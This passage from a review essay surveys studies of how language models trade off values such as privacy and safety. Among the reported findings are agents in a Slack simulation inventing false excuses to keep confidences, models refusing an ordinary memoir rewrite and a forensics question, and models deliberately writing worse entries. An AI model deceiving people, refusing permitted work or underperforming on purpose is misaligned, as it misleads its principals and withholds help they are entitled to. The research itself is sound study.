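Model judges often disagree. In another part of the study, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published rules. Claude flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as problematic, and o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang, and the model refused. Gemini defended the refusal as serving the user's interests, while Claude judged that users were entitled to rewrite their own family's material. Models that score values could easily disagree in the same way, because they also have to interpret broad principles.

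Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Philosophy Bench, a 2026 test by Benedict Brady, gives models 100 ethical scenarios and scores their answers by how far they favour duties or good outcomes. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decide the scores by majority vote. Opus and Gemini were also among the models tested, so a view of ethics shared by the judges could raise those two models' scores, and the majority vote would not correct this.

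### Fitting a model of the chooser

Cognitive scientists have a more ambitious method. They write an equation for how a person with several goals would choose, and then find the weights that best explain the choices they observe. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied an equation for polite speech that other researchers had developed to explain how people talk. Each model read about someone who had, for example, baked a cake that the speaker privately rated from one to five stars. It then had to choose among eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The equation gives each remark *u* a total utility:

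*U*(*u*) = *w*_inf × *U*_inf(*u*) + *w*_soc × *U*_soc(*u*) + *w*_pre × *U*_pre(*u*)

The first term is higher when the listener can infer the true rating from the remark, and the second is higher when she infers a flattering one. The third is higher when the remark shows her the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(α*U*), where α sets how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest *U*. The weights act like those in the staff's rule for disclosure.

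In the original study, people who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to be indirect about bad work, calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, but by more than they shifted people's.

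This method doesn't require anyone to decide which value each remark stands for. The researchers also asked the models separately whether each remark was true of each rating, so they could tell whether a model's choices reflected kindness or a different interpretation of "not amazing". The weights are only as reliable as the equation. On data held back from the fitting, the equation's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This is weak evidence for the equation, since a different one might have predicted just as well. To use the method in the school, someone would first have to specify how much privacy and safety each possible reply preserves.

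### Errors in labelling values

A value ranking inferred from dilemmas depends heavily on which values each option is labelled with. Chiu and colleagues built the AIRiskDilemmas dataset by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 simple questions about AI behaviour into ten detailed dilemmas, then sampling 3,000 of them. The same model named the values behind each option and sorted them into the 16 classes. LitmusValues, the evaluation built on this dataset, gives each value an Elo rating based on its wins and losses.

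In one dilemma, which closely resembles the school case, an AI writing teacher finds what looks like a "coded cry for help" about a pupil's home life in her essay, but its instructions cover only the technical side of grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Chiu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between care and privacy. But a model might stay silent to follow its instructions rather than to protect the pupil's privacy, and a model might report to keep her safe. If the choices were labelled with those values instead, they would support a different ranking.

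Human checks catch only some of these errors. For 150 of the dilemmas, two annotators rated how well each value supported its option, and the average was 4.25 out of 5. The labels were therefore plausible, but other values might have been equally plausible and had more influence on the model. In the Reddit study, where GPT-4o did the labelling, two of the researchers approved 92 per cent of 800 labels, but they could see GPT-4o's label and justification, which makes it easier to agree.

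Random labelling mistakes mostly make the differences between values look smaller. If one dilemma in ten had its two labels swapped, a true win rate of 70 per cent would appear as 66 per cent. Systematic mistakes can change the ranking. If a labeller regularly filed protecting a child under "care" instead of "safety", safety would lose wins and fall in the ranking even though the models' choices had not changed.

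Grouping labels can also hide where a value ranks. Chen and colleagues merged GPT-4o's 2,288 distinct labels into four broad values: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. Privacy isn't one of the four, so their final ranking cannot show its position.

### Where models from different developers agree and differ

Chiu and colleagues ran LitmusValues on more than 20 models. Privacy came first or second in every developer's flagship model, while creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently near the bottom. They suggest that privacy ranks high because developers emphasise data protection, partly in response to laws against privacy breaches in many countries. The dataset may also have contributed, since privacy violation was one of the seven kinds of risky behaviour its dilemmas targeted. The older finding that GPT-4-turbo favoured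 transparency over privacy doesn't contradict this result, since it came from a different model facing everyday dilemmas, but it is a reason not to assume that models always rank privacy above other values.

Models disagreed more about care, which ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger and smaller models from the same family mostly ranked values alike, except for Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral, whose versions differed greatly on values such as care and freedom. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. The models agreed more on the Reddit dilemmas, where all three put growth above connection with other people.

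Zhang and colleagues found clearer differences between developers. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had three models write questions that set random pairs of these values against each other. Adding versions in which the user leaned towards one side brought the total to more than 410,000 questions. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered them.

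Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI models efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth and critical thinking. Models also differed on other values, such as business effectiveness, but those differences did not follow which company made the model. All these differences were measured on the 43,960 questions on which the models disagreed strongly, so they exaggerate how differently the models would answer ordinary questions.

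Models from different developers also behaved differently on Philosophy Bench. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a duty, and that Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-oriented of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied on users' wishes and mostly avoided moral language. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Refusing protects the customers' privacy, but the benchmark records only that the model put duty first.

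A ranking is more useful if it predicts choices it was not fitted to. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher who signs as Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to Zhang and colleagues' data for each model, with an extra term for questions that lean towards one value. In each of 50 random splits, Tim fitted the scale to 90 per cent of the questions and predicted which value the model would favour in the rest. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

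Low accuracy for o4-mini could mean that it has no consistent ranking or that it is nearly indifferent between most values, since either would make its choices hard to predict. High accuracy can come partly from comparisons that are easy to predict, because the list includes items like "ethical negligence" and "manipulation", which lose to almost anything in some models. A value can also win with a low score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to explain how police recover deleted files and scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". If the higher score counts as a win, legal justice won even though the model hardly served it.

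Tim then used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, to test whether the rankings carried over to longer conversations. The test covered the four models with high accuracy and 20 pairs of values for which the scales predicted strong preferences. The rankings predicted the outcomes better than chance, especially when the scores were far apart. For example, Grok 4 scored "dramatic craft" 7.10 points above "narrative restraint", which implies that it would favour the former more than 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 1.73, which implies about 85 per cent, and its rankings predicted its behaviour less well.

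A second test did not support the rankings. Tim rewrote requests that models might refuse so that they appealed to values a model ranked highly. Overall, this did not make refusals less common. The only exception was Grok 4 on one set of questions, and that result may have been chance. Tim suggests that training has given the models something like fixed rules about refusing, which override their other values. If so, a scale fitted to ordinary questions would miss cases where one value has something close to lexical priority.

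### The case for one coherent ordering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that a model's choices reflect a single ordering. They gave 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or AI systems becoming citizens of Japan. Each model had to say which it preferred, usually ten times per prompt and with the options in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

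P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Outcomes that the model judges less consistently can have a larger variance.

Larger models' choices fitted the scale better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and several changes of wording. More capable models also had more similar utilities. This is compatible with the differences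 that Zhang and colleagues found, because they looked only at questions that divided the models.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for saving *N* lives in a country, measured on the fitted scale, closely followed *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. They used this relationship to calculate exchange rates, or how many lives in one country the model valued as much as a given number in another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

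The basic result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of scale to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

Critics can object that many of these comparisons are easy. The 500 outcomes include receiving $10 and an asteroid causing global devastation, and a model could rank those two with hardly any settled values. The sampling procedure targeted close pairs, but the low rate of cycles was measured on random triples, so it is weaker evidence about difficult conflicts.

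Another objection concerns how Mazeika and colleagues treat position bias. GPT-4o sometimes picked option A whichever outcome it stood for, and they counted this as indifference by averaging over both orders. In one example, it consistently chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but always picked A when the amount was $3,000. Averaging made the scale fit better, but it would do so even if the habit of picking A had nothing to do with indifference, because it removes a distortion. The gap between $3,000 and $10,000 is also too large to test for indifference. A model that was truly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it kept picking A, the two options might be incommensurable for it, or its preferences might just be coarse.

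In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested improvements of this kind. They had Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. For GPT-5.4, this held across all seven versions in only 41.3 per cent of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so coherence did not always increase with size.

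A single small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, so the percentages show that incoherence is common but don't measure how severe it is. The ladders also depend on Opus 4.6's judgements of what is an improvement, though people reviewed them and the order had to match GPT-5.5's judgements. Still, these results are stronger evidence against a single ordering than the car example is for one, because they come from thousands of comparisons on the original outcomes.

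Numerical answers raise similar problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The paper concludes that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) challenges the exchange rates between lives more directly, reporting that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting where it is deployed.

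Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but the promise had some effect, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

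Mazeika and colleagues' scale also ranks outcomes, which doesn't necessarily give a ranking of values. A model that told the parents when the risk was high and kept the pupil's secret when it was low could fit the scale perfectly without always putting privacy or safety first.

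## What models choose when privacy and safety conflict

Researchers have rarely asked language models to choose directly between one person's privacy and someone's safety. Most related studies set one of these values against another value, such as safety against autonomy or confidentiality against honesty. The closest studies are about sharing personal data for public health and about governments restricting rights in an emergency.

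### Priorities in the abstract

In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models about values that developers of an AI system might have to balance. They first checked how consistently 23 models chose, then compared 15 of them with people and studied eight in depth, including o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. The human answers came from a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which covered a representative sample of the US public and 140 AI practitioners.

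The models had to resolve five conflicts: privacy against performance, privacy against fairness, fairness against performance, safety against autonomy, and safety against transparency. Each came up in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. The models consistently favoured safety over autonomy and transparency, and they generally put privacy and fairness above performance. They split on privacy against fairness, where the two Gemini models and Phi-4 expressed no clear preference in more than half of their answers.

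None of the pairs set privacy against safety. Privacy was paired only with fairness and performance, and safety only with autonomy and transparency, so the results can't be combined to compare the two. A Bradley–Terry scale would fit these choices equally well with privacy far above safety or far below it. The result on autonomy is relevant to the school case, because telling the parents against the pupil's wishes overrides her autonomy as well as her privacy. However, these models were considering what an AI system should be like, so "safety" was closer to the engineers' sense of the word.

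In one further task, the models picked the five most important of twelve values. In another, they rated how important seven of those values were in each setting. The results give conflicting hints about whether the models value privacy or safety more. They picked safety in 98 per cent of runs and privacy in 88 per cent, but they rated privacy near the top and safety second from the bottom, above only autonomy.

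The choice of settings explains part of safety's low rating. A music streaming service poses little risk of injury, and most models did not call safety extremely important there or in marketing. In medicine, they rated most values extremely important. The models also rated transparency above safety but chose safety when the two clashed, so the importance they give a value in general is a poor guide to what they choose in a conflict.

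Yamani and colleagues measured agreement with people by rank correlation. These are the averages for the eight models:

| Task | US public | AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the five most important values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating importance in each setting | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Resolving conflicts between values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

They conclude that the models were generally closer to practitioners than to the public. For these eight models, that is clear only in the first task, where the models and practitioners picked the same five values, while the public preferred performance to fairness. In the conflicts, the public and practitioners agreed so closely that a model could hardly match one without matching the other.

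Yamani and colleagues also replaced the names of values with near-synonyms, such as "data protection" for privacy. The top five values stayed the same for seven of the eight models. In the eighth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, autonomy sometimes replaced privacy in the top five. This is a lenient test, because the researchers had chosen these eight models for their consistency. Some of the smaller models they excluded chose almost at random.

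The models' importance ratings predicted their rankings in a practical task only slightly better than chance. Yamani and colleagues asked the models to rank requirements for four applications, including a glucose monitor for people with diabetes and a system that predicts credit card defaults. The requirements represented six of the values. Of the 192 ranks, 17.7 per cent matched the earlier ratings exactly and about 78 per cent were within two places. Shuffling six values at random would produce about 17 per cent exact matches and put 67 per cent within two places.

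Safety accounted for the most mismatches. Models that had not rated it extremely important in marketing or streaming gave it high priority when given a concrete requirement. Performance came first or second in three of the four applications, although the same models had preferred privacy and fairness to performance when asked directly. These answers may be consistent, because a glucose monitor that gives wrong readings can injure a patient, and a model may put performance first there for safety reasons. Another possible explanation is that some of the requirements, which o1-mini drafted, sounded more urgent than others.

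### Privacy against public health and public order

Sharing health data in an epidemic brings privacy and safety closer to direct conflict, because one person's information may protect many others. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B. Each model completed three questionnaires 100 times. The questionnaires measured concern about privacy, readiness to help others, and acceptance of data sharing for public health, including willingness to sacrifice privacy. The conflict in the study is therefore between privacy and helping others, and safety is the reason for helping.

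Among the nine models with reported averages, average acceptance of data sharing ranged from 2.49 for Mistral 7B to 3.81 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 1 to 7. All nine were below the midpoint of 4, so they leaned against giving up privacy, as did the people Kokkoris and Kamleitner surveyed in 2020, who averaged 2.86. But a model has no medical records or movements of its own to reveal, so when it rates its willingness to sacrifice its privacy, it is at most describing what an imagined person would do.

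Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models' values predicted their choices about sharing. Other researchers have measured this by the gap between a model's score for a value and its score for an action. That method fails when two values favour opposite choices. Suppose a model scores 6 for privacy concern, 6 for helping others and 3 for sharing. Someone guided only by concern for others might score 6 for sharing, a gap of 3 from the model's score. Someone guided only by privacy might score 2, a gap of 1. If the model scored 5 for sharing instead, the gaps would be 1 and 3. In either case, a researcher could conclude that the model ignored its values by comparing its score with the value it followed less.

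Their alternative is to check the direction in which each value pulls. In people, greater concern about privacy goes with less sharing, and greater readiness to help goes with more. Chen and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which works like several regressions at once and allows for noise in the questionnaires. With two values and three measures of sharing, they had six relationships to estimate for each model. They gave each relationship a loss:

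loss = −ln Φ(*a* × β / SE)

Here β is the estimated strength of the relationship and SE is its standard error. The sign *a* is +1 where the relationship is positive in people and −1 where it is negative, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is 0.02 for an estimate two standard errors from zero in the same direction as in people, 0.69 for an estimate of exactly zero, and 3.78 for an estimate two standard errors from zero in the opposite direction. The model's Value–Action Alignment Rate is the average of the six losses so, despite its name, a lower rate means a closer match to people.

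GPT-4o scored 0.11, GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 both scored about 0.23, Mistral 7B scored 2.27, and Qwen3-14B scored 4.91. The calculation failed for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 because their answers varied too little or were too strongly correlated. In runs where Mistral's answers showed more willingness to help others, they tended to show less acceptance of sharing. Its averages hide this because they look consistent, with high concern about privacy and little willingness to share.

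If a model's values had no connection with its choices, its score would average about 1 by chance. The scores of 0.86 for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which Chen and colleagues call weak alignment, are therefore compatible with no alignment. When the questionnaire about sharing came first, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.11 to 1.09 or 1.55, depending on the order of the other two questionnaires. In the main experiment, each prompt included a summary of the model's earlier questionnaire scores, so GPT-4o may partly have been keeping its later answers consistent with them.

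A more fundamental difference is that the human studies compare people who hold different values, while Chen and colleagues compared repeated random samples from a single model. Even a perfect score would show only that each value affects the model's judgements in the same direction as it affects people's, not how much of one value the model would give up for the other.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models to judge governments instead. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered each right at two levels of severity and in three situations: normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster. Translations into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152. The researchers tested eleven models in 2025,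 including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick. A model judge scored their free-text answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

In one of the privacy scenarios, a hurricane has forced people into government shelters. Officials install cameras, inspect residents' phones, and make them wear wristbands that track their movements and record their interactions. The government argues that this prevents disease and deters crime, but it also wants to stop misinformation and disruptive organising. A model that rejects the plan may therefore be defending free speech as much as privacy.

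Only six scenarios in each language restrict privacy, one for each combination of severity and situation. Samway and colleagues do not list privacy among the rights that models readily agreed to limit (property, freedom of movement and education) or among those the models most resisted limiting (freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and equal recognition before the law).

In the broader results, all the models were less willing to limit political and civil rights, the category that includes privacy, than economic, social and cultural ones. They accepted minor restrictions more readily than severe ones, and severe restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in normal times. If the same pattern holds for privacy, neither privacy nor safety always takes priority. A model that always put privacy first would not accept more intrusion in an emergency,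 and one that always put safety first would not be less willing to accept severe intrusions than minor ones.

Answers also varied with language and assigned role. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average endorsement was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 by default, but came close to 5 when its system prompt cast it as a staunch defender of government authority. The same prompt in English moved Claude Sonnet 4's average only to 2.4.

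Four computer science graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios to provide a human comparison. Their average rating was 2.86, but any two of them chose the same rating only 21 per cent of the time. Nine of the eleven models differed significantly from the students in free text, and none did on a rating scale. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that models can look well calibrated in one format and diverge in another. The sizes of the differences don't support this very well. Mistral Medium 3 was 0.39 points above the students on the rating scale and 0.28 points above them in free text, yet only the smaller difference was statistically significant. Noisier data on the rating scale could explain why no model differed significantly there.

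### Keeping a confidence when someone may be hurt

Deciding about one pupil's secret, as the school's staff must, differs from approving a public policy. *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) tested QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B on two dilemmas of this more personal kind, ten times each. One set a person's privacy against disclosing that they had a contagious disease, and the other set confidentiality against reporting safety violations at a company.

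Mahajan analysed the language of the answers, partly by counting words associated with five kinds of safety concern. In the disease dilemma, words about collective welfare made up about 46 per cent of these words for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ and 33 per cent for Gemma 3. Words about protecting individuals made up about 40 per cent for all three. In the company dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ used mostly words about protecting individuals, while Gemma 3 wrote more about immediate harm.

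These figures do not measure whether the models would disclose anything, because a model can discuss the public's welfare at length and still keep the patient's secret. The categories are also ambiguous, since "protecting the individual" could mean guarding a patient's privacy or saving a worker from injury. The study is better evidence of which considerations models mention than of how they rank them.

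Professional rules offer a clearer standard. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers must normally keep confidences, but their codes allow exceptions, some of which depend on how serious the danger is. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Llama and Gemma models, on scenarios built from 24 professional and regulatory documents. It scored each recommendation by whether it matched the professional rule. The score therefore measures whether a model applies confidentiality correctly in a given profession, and safety counts only where the rule allows for it.

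On confidentiality, the models' recommendations scored 97.9 per cent in finance, 94.3 in law, 94.2 in national security and 90.6 in medicine. Medicine's score was the lowest for any combination of profession and value in the main experiment, which also covered honesty and autonomy. Across all three values, the models rarely made mistakes about exceptions. When they did, they more often followed the default rule when an exception applied than invoked an exception that did not apply.

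In a second experiment, which reveals more about safety, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same situations, keeping both on the same side of the professional threshold. In the medical confidentiality cases, the correct answer was to keep the secret in both versions, but ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30.0 per cent.

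These models behaved as if they were trading privacy off against safety at every level of risk, whereas the profession protects privacy until the risk reaches a threshold. In the school example, the models would tell the parents at a 10 per cent risk, while the profession would keep the secret until the risk reached 25 per cent. Some people would prefer the models' answer, but it would break a rule that the pupils had been told they could rely on.

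The models also disclosed more at high stakes in cases about honesty. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 per cent on medical honesty when withholding information could have serious consequences, but 8.8 per cent when the consequences seemed minor, although the duty to be open was the same. Higher stakes therefore seem to make models more likely to reveal information, whether doing so follows or breaks the professional rule.

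The main weakness is the small number of situations. The second experiment's 144 scenarios were versions of only 18 situations, with changes to the stakes, the model's role and whether the profession was named, so each figure for a single profession and value depends on very few stories. No practising professional checked the answers that counted as correct, and the three judges that did the scoring were themselves models. In national security cases about protecting an institution's secrets, the judges' combined scores for the models were 88.2 per cent at high stakes and 9.9 per cent at low stakes, but one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, found almost no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore treat that result only as an illustration.

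Even when models gave the right answer, they often did not cite the profession's rule. The 12 models cited the relevant professional framework in 46.1 per cent of answers and a general principle in almost as many. A model that keeps a patient's secret because "privacy matters" may be unable to identify when a doctor is allowed to reveal it.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested how agents act on such judgements when pressed to explain themselves. It simulated a company's Slack workspace where employees' personal agents assign the team's work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they will not work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed women and made sexist comments. One of them has to be paired with him, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can invent an excuse, reveal her secret, decline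 to explain, or give in and let her be paired with Bob.

The conflict here is between confidentiality, honesty and completing the task. For Alice, privacy and safety mostly align, since keeping her secret and keeping her away from Bob both protect her. They conflict for Carol, because if Alice's agent wins by hiding the reason, Carol has to work with Bob, whom she is also avoiding, and nobody in the discussion learns why that is a problem.

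The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at three levels of instruction about confidentiality. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without any instruction, 71 per cent of the agents revealed that their employee was avoiding Bob. When the researchers told them in the system prompt not to reveal or hint at anything private, 29 per cent still did so. A strong and specific instruction reduced the figure to 1 per cent.

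Secrecy often led to deception and deadlock. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 made false claims or passed off some other true fact as their real reason, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Most runs also ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave way. Taraz and colleagues deliberately ruled out the easiest solution by telling the agents not to hand the decision to someone else, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often an agent would have to choose between these options.

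The agents' behaviour contrasts with the results of Chiu and colleagues' questionnaire-style dilemmas, in which privacy ranked first or second for every developer's flagship model. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models were different. But most of these agents disclosed a serious confidence unless someone had told them to keep it, so it is risky to assume that a model that chooses privacy in a written dilemma will protect it when acting as an agent.

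### What the developers' rules ask for

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's position on these conflicts in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He argued that adults' conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also listed exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and the company might pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the user's parents, and will contact the authorities if it cannot reach the parents and harm is imminent. Altman acknowledged that the principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI had resolved the conflict.

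The policy for adults resembles a threshold rule. The policy for teenagers sounds like lexical priority but falls slightly short of it, because OpenAI does not promise to tell parents about every small risk. Both parts of the statement describe what the company and its monitoring systems will do, not what a model should advise when a teacher asks about someone else's child. None of the six studies compares how models treat teenagers' secrets with how they treat adults' secrets, so they can't show whether OpenAI's models draw the same distinction as the company.

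OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits them from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18 that put their safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. For everyone else, the document mainly ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the business deploying the model, then the user's. A model that follows this order should keep a secret more reliably when the system prompt instructs it to. The agents in the Slack simulation did so, although the disclosure rates come from other developers' models.

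Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Its long, unordered list of values for Claude to weigh includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, as well as the safety of vulnerable groups. This is close to Ross's view that duties have to be weighed case by case. The constitution gives being "broadly safe" the highest priority, but that phrase means not undermining human oversight of AI, so this priority does not put people's physical safety above their privacy.

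Some of its rules are firmer. Claude should always be willing to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has said. It may decline to reveal something, but it should basically never lie. Under this rule, Alice's agent in the Slack simulation could refuse to explain but could not invent an excuse for her.

It is hard to test whether a model follows a document that mostly asks for good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, before Anthropic published the current constitution, so the model's resistance to restricting rights is not clear evidence of the constitution's effect. In the study of professional rules, the two Claude models were among the strongest overall, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi say they cannot separate the effect of training on written principles from everything else that Claude models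 share.

In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough and mistakes could be serious. In the school case, Claude could recommend telling the pupil's parents if the staff asked it whether to. If it were running as an agent and found the messages by itself, it should probably raise them with the staff under this rule and let them decide whether to contact the parents or the police.

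## Whether the choices survive rewording and reordering

Researchers who study how models choose between values often ask each question in only one or two ways. Their results are useful only if the model would make the same choices if the questions were phrased differently. A model has rewording stability if it makes the same choice when the wording, order or labels change but the relevant reasons stay the same.

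Suppose the school's staff ask the assistant whether to (A) tell the pupil's parents or (B) keep her secret. The following changes give it no new reason to prefer either option:

- listing the secret first
- labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B
- writing "inform her mother and father" instead of "tell the parents"
- asking whether the school should *not* tell the parents, and reading the answer the other way round

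The last change is tricky because someone who thinks either option is permissible can consistently deny both that the school should tell the parents and that it should not. Agreeing with both statements would be incoherent.

Other changes look like rewording but alter the question. *Mind the Gap* asked models about reporting a crime in four ways, including "Would you report it?" and "Would people in that position report it?" The models favoured reporting more often when they spoke for themselves than when they predicted what people would do. A sensible person could also answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so this difference isn't instability. Adding facts about the parents changes the reasons for an answer, and telling the assistant to act as a counsellor changes its instructions, so a different answer may be right in either case.

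### Random variation and the effect of wording

Because of sampling, a model can also give different answers to the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and avoided a clear answer in most of the rest. A researcher who asked it once in each of two wordings could easily get opposite answers by chance and wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

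*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. To measure how often verdicts change by chance, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each original post three times. GPT-4.1's three verdicts differed for 3.9 per cent of posts, and DeepSeek V3's for 13.4 per cent. To test the effect of wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts, and the four models judged the new versions.

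Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts and probably had a slight effect beyond random variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the changes as no more than random variation, but their comparison overstates that variation. They counted a post as varying randomly if any of three runs differed, while an edited post had only one chance to get a new verdict. Even so, edits changed 7.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly twice its measured random variation.

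Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts, far more than chance could explain. The retold versions also dropped the forum's slang and came with different instructions, so the change in point of view may not be the only cause.

Changing the instructions had large effects even when the post stayed the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt altered 22.5 per cent. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, 55 per cent of verdicts changed, and the models blamed the person asking much less often. Some of that 55 per cent is sorting error, because another model sorted the free replies into categories, and two people who checked a sample agreed on only 66 per cent of them. The sample for these tests contained an equal number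 of each kind of verdict, including the kinds that change most easily, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 24.3 per cent for point of view.

### How averaging hides position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it stands in the list. The Bradley–Terry formula can include it as an extra term *b*, the pull of the first position:

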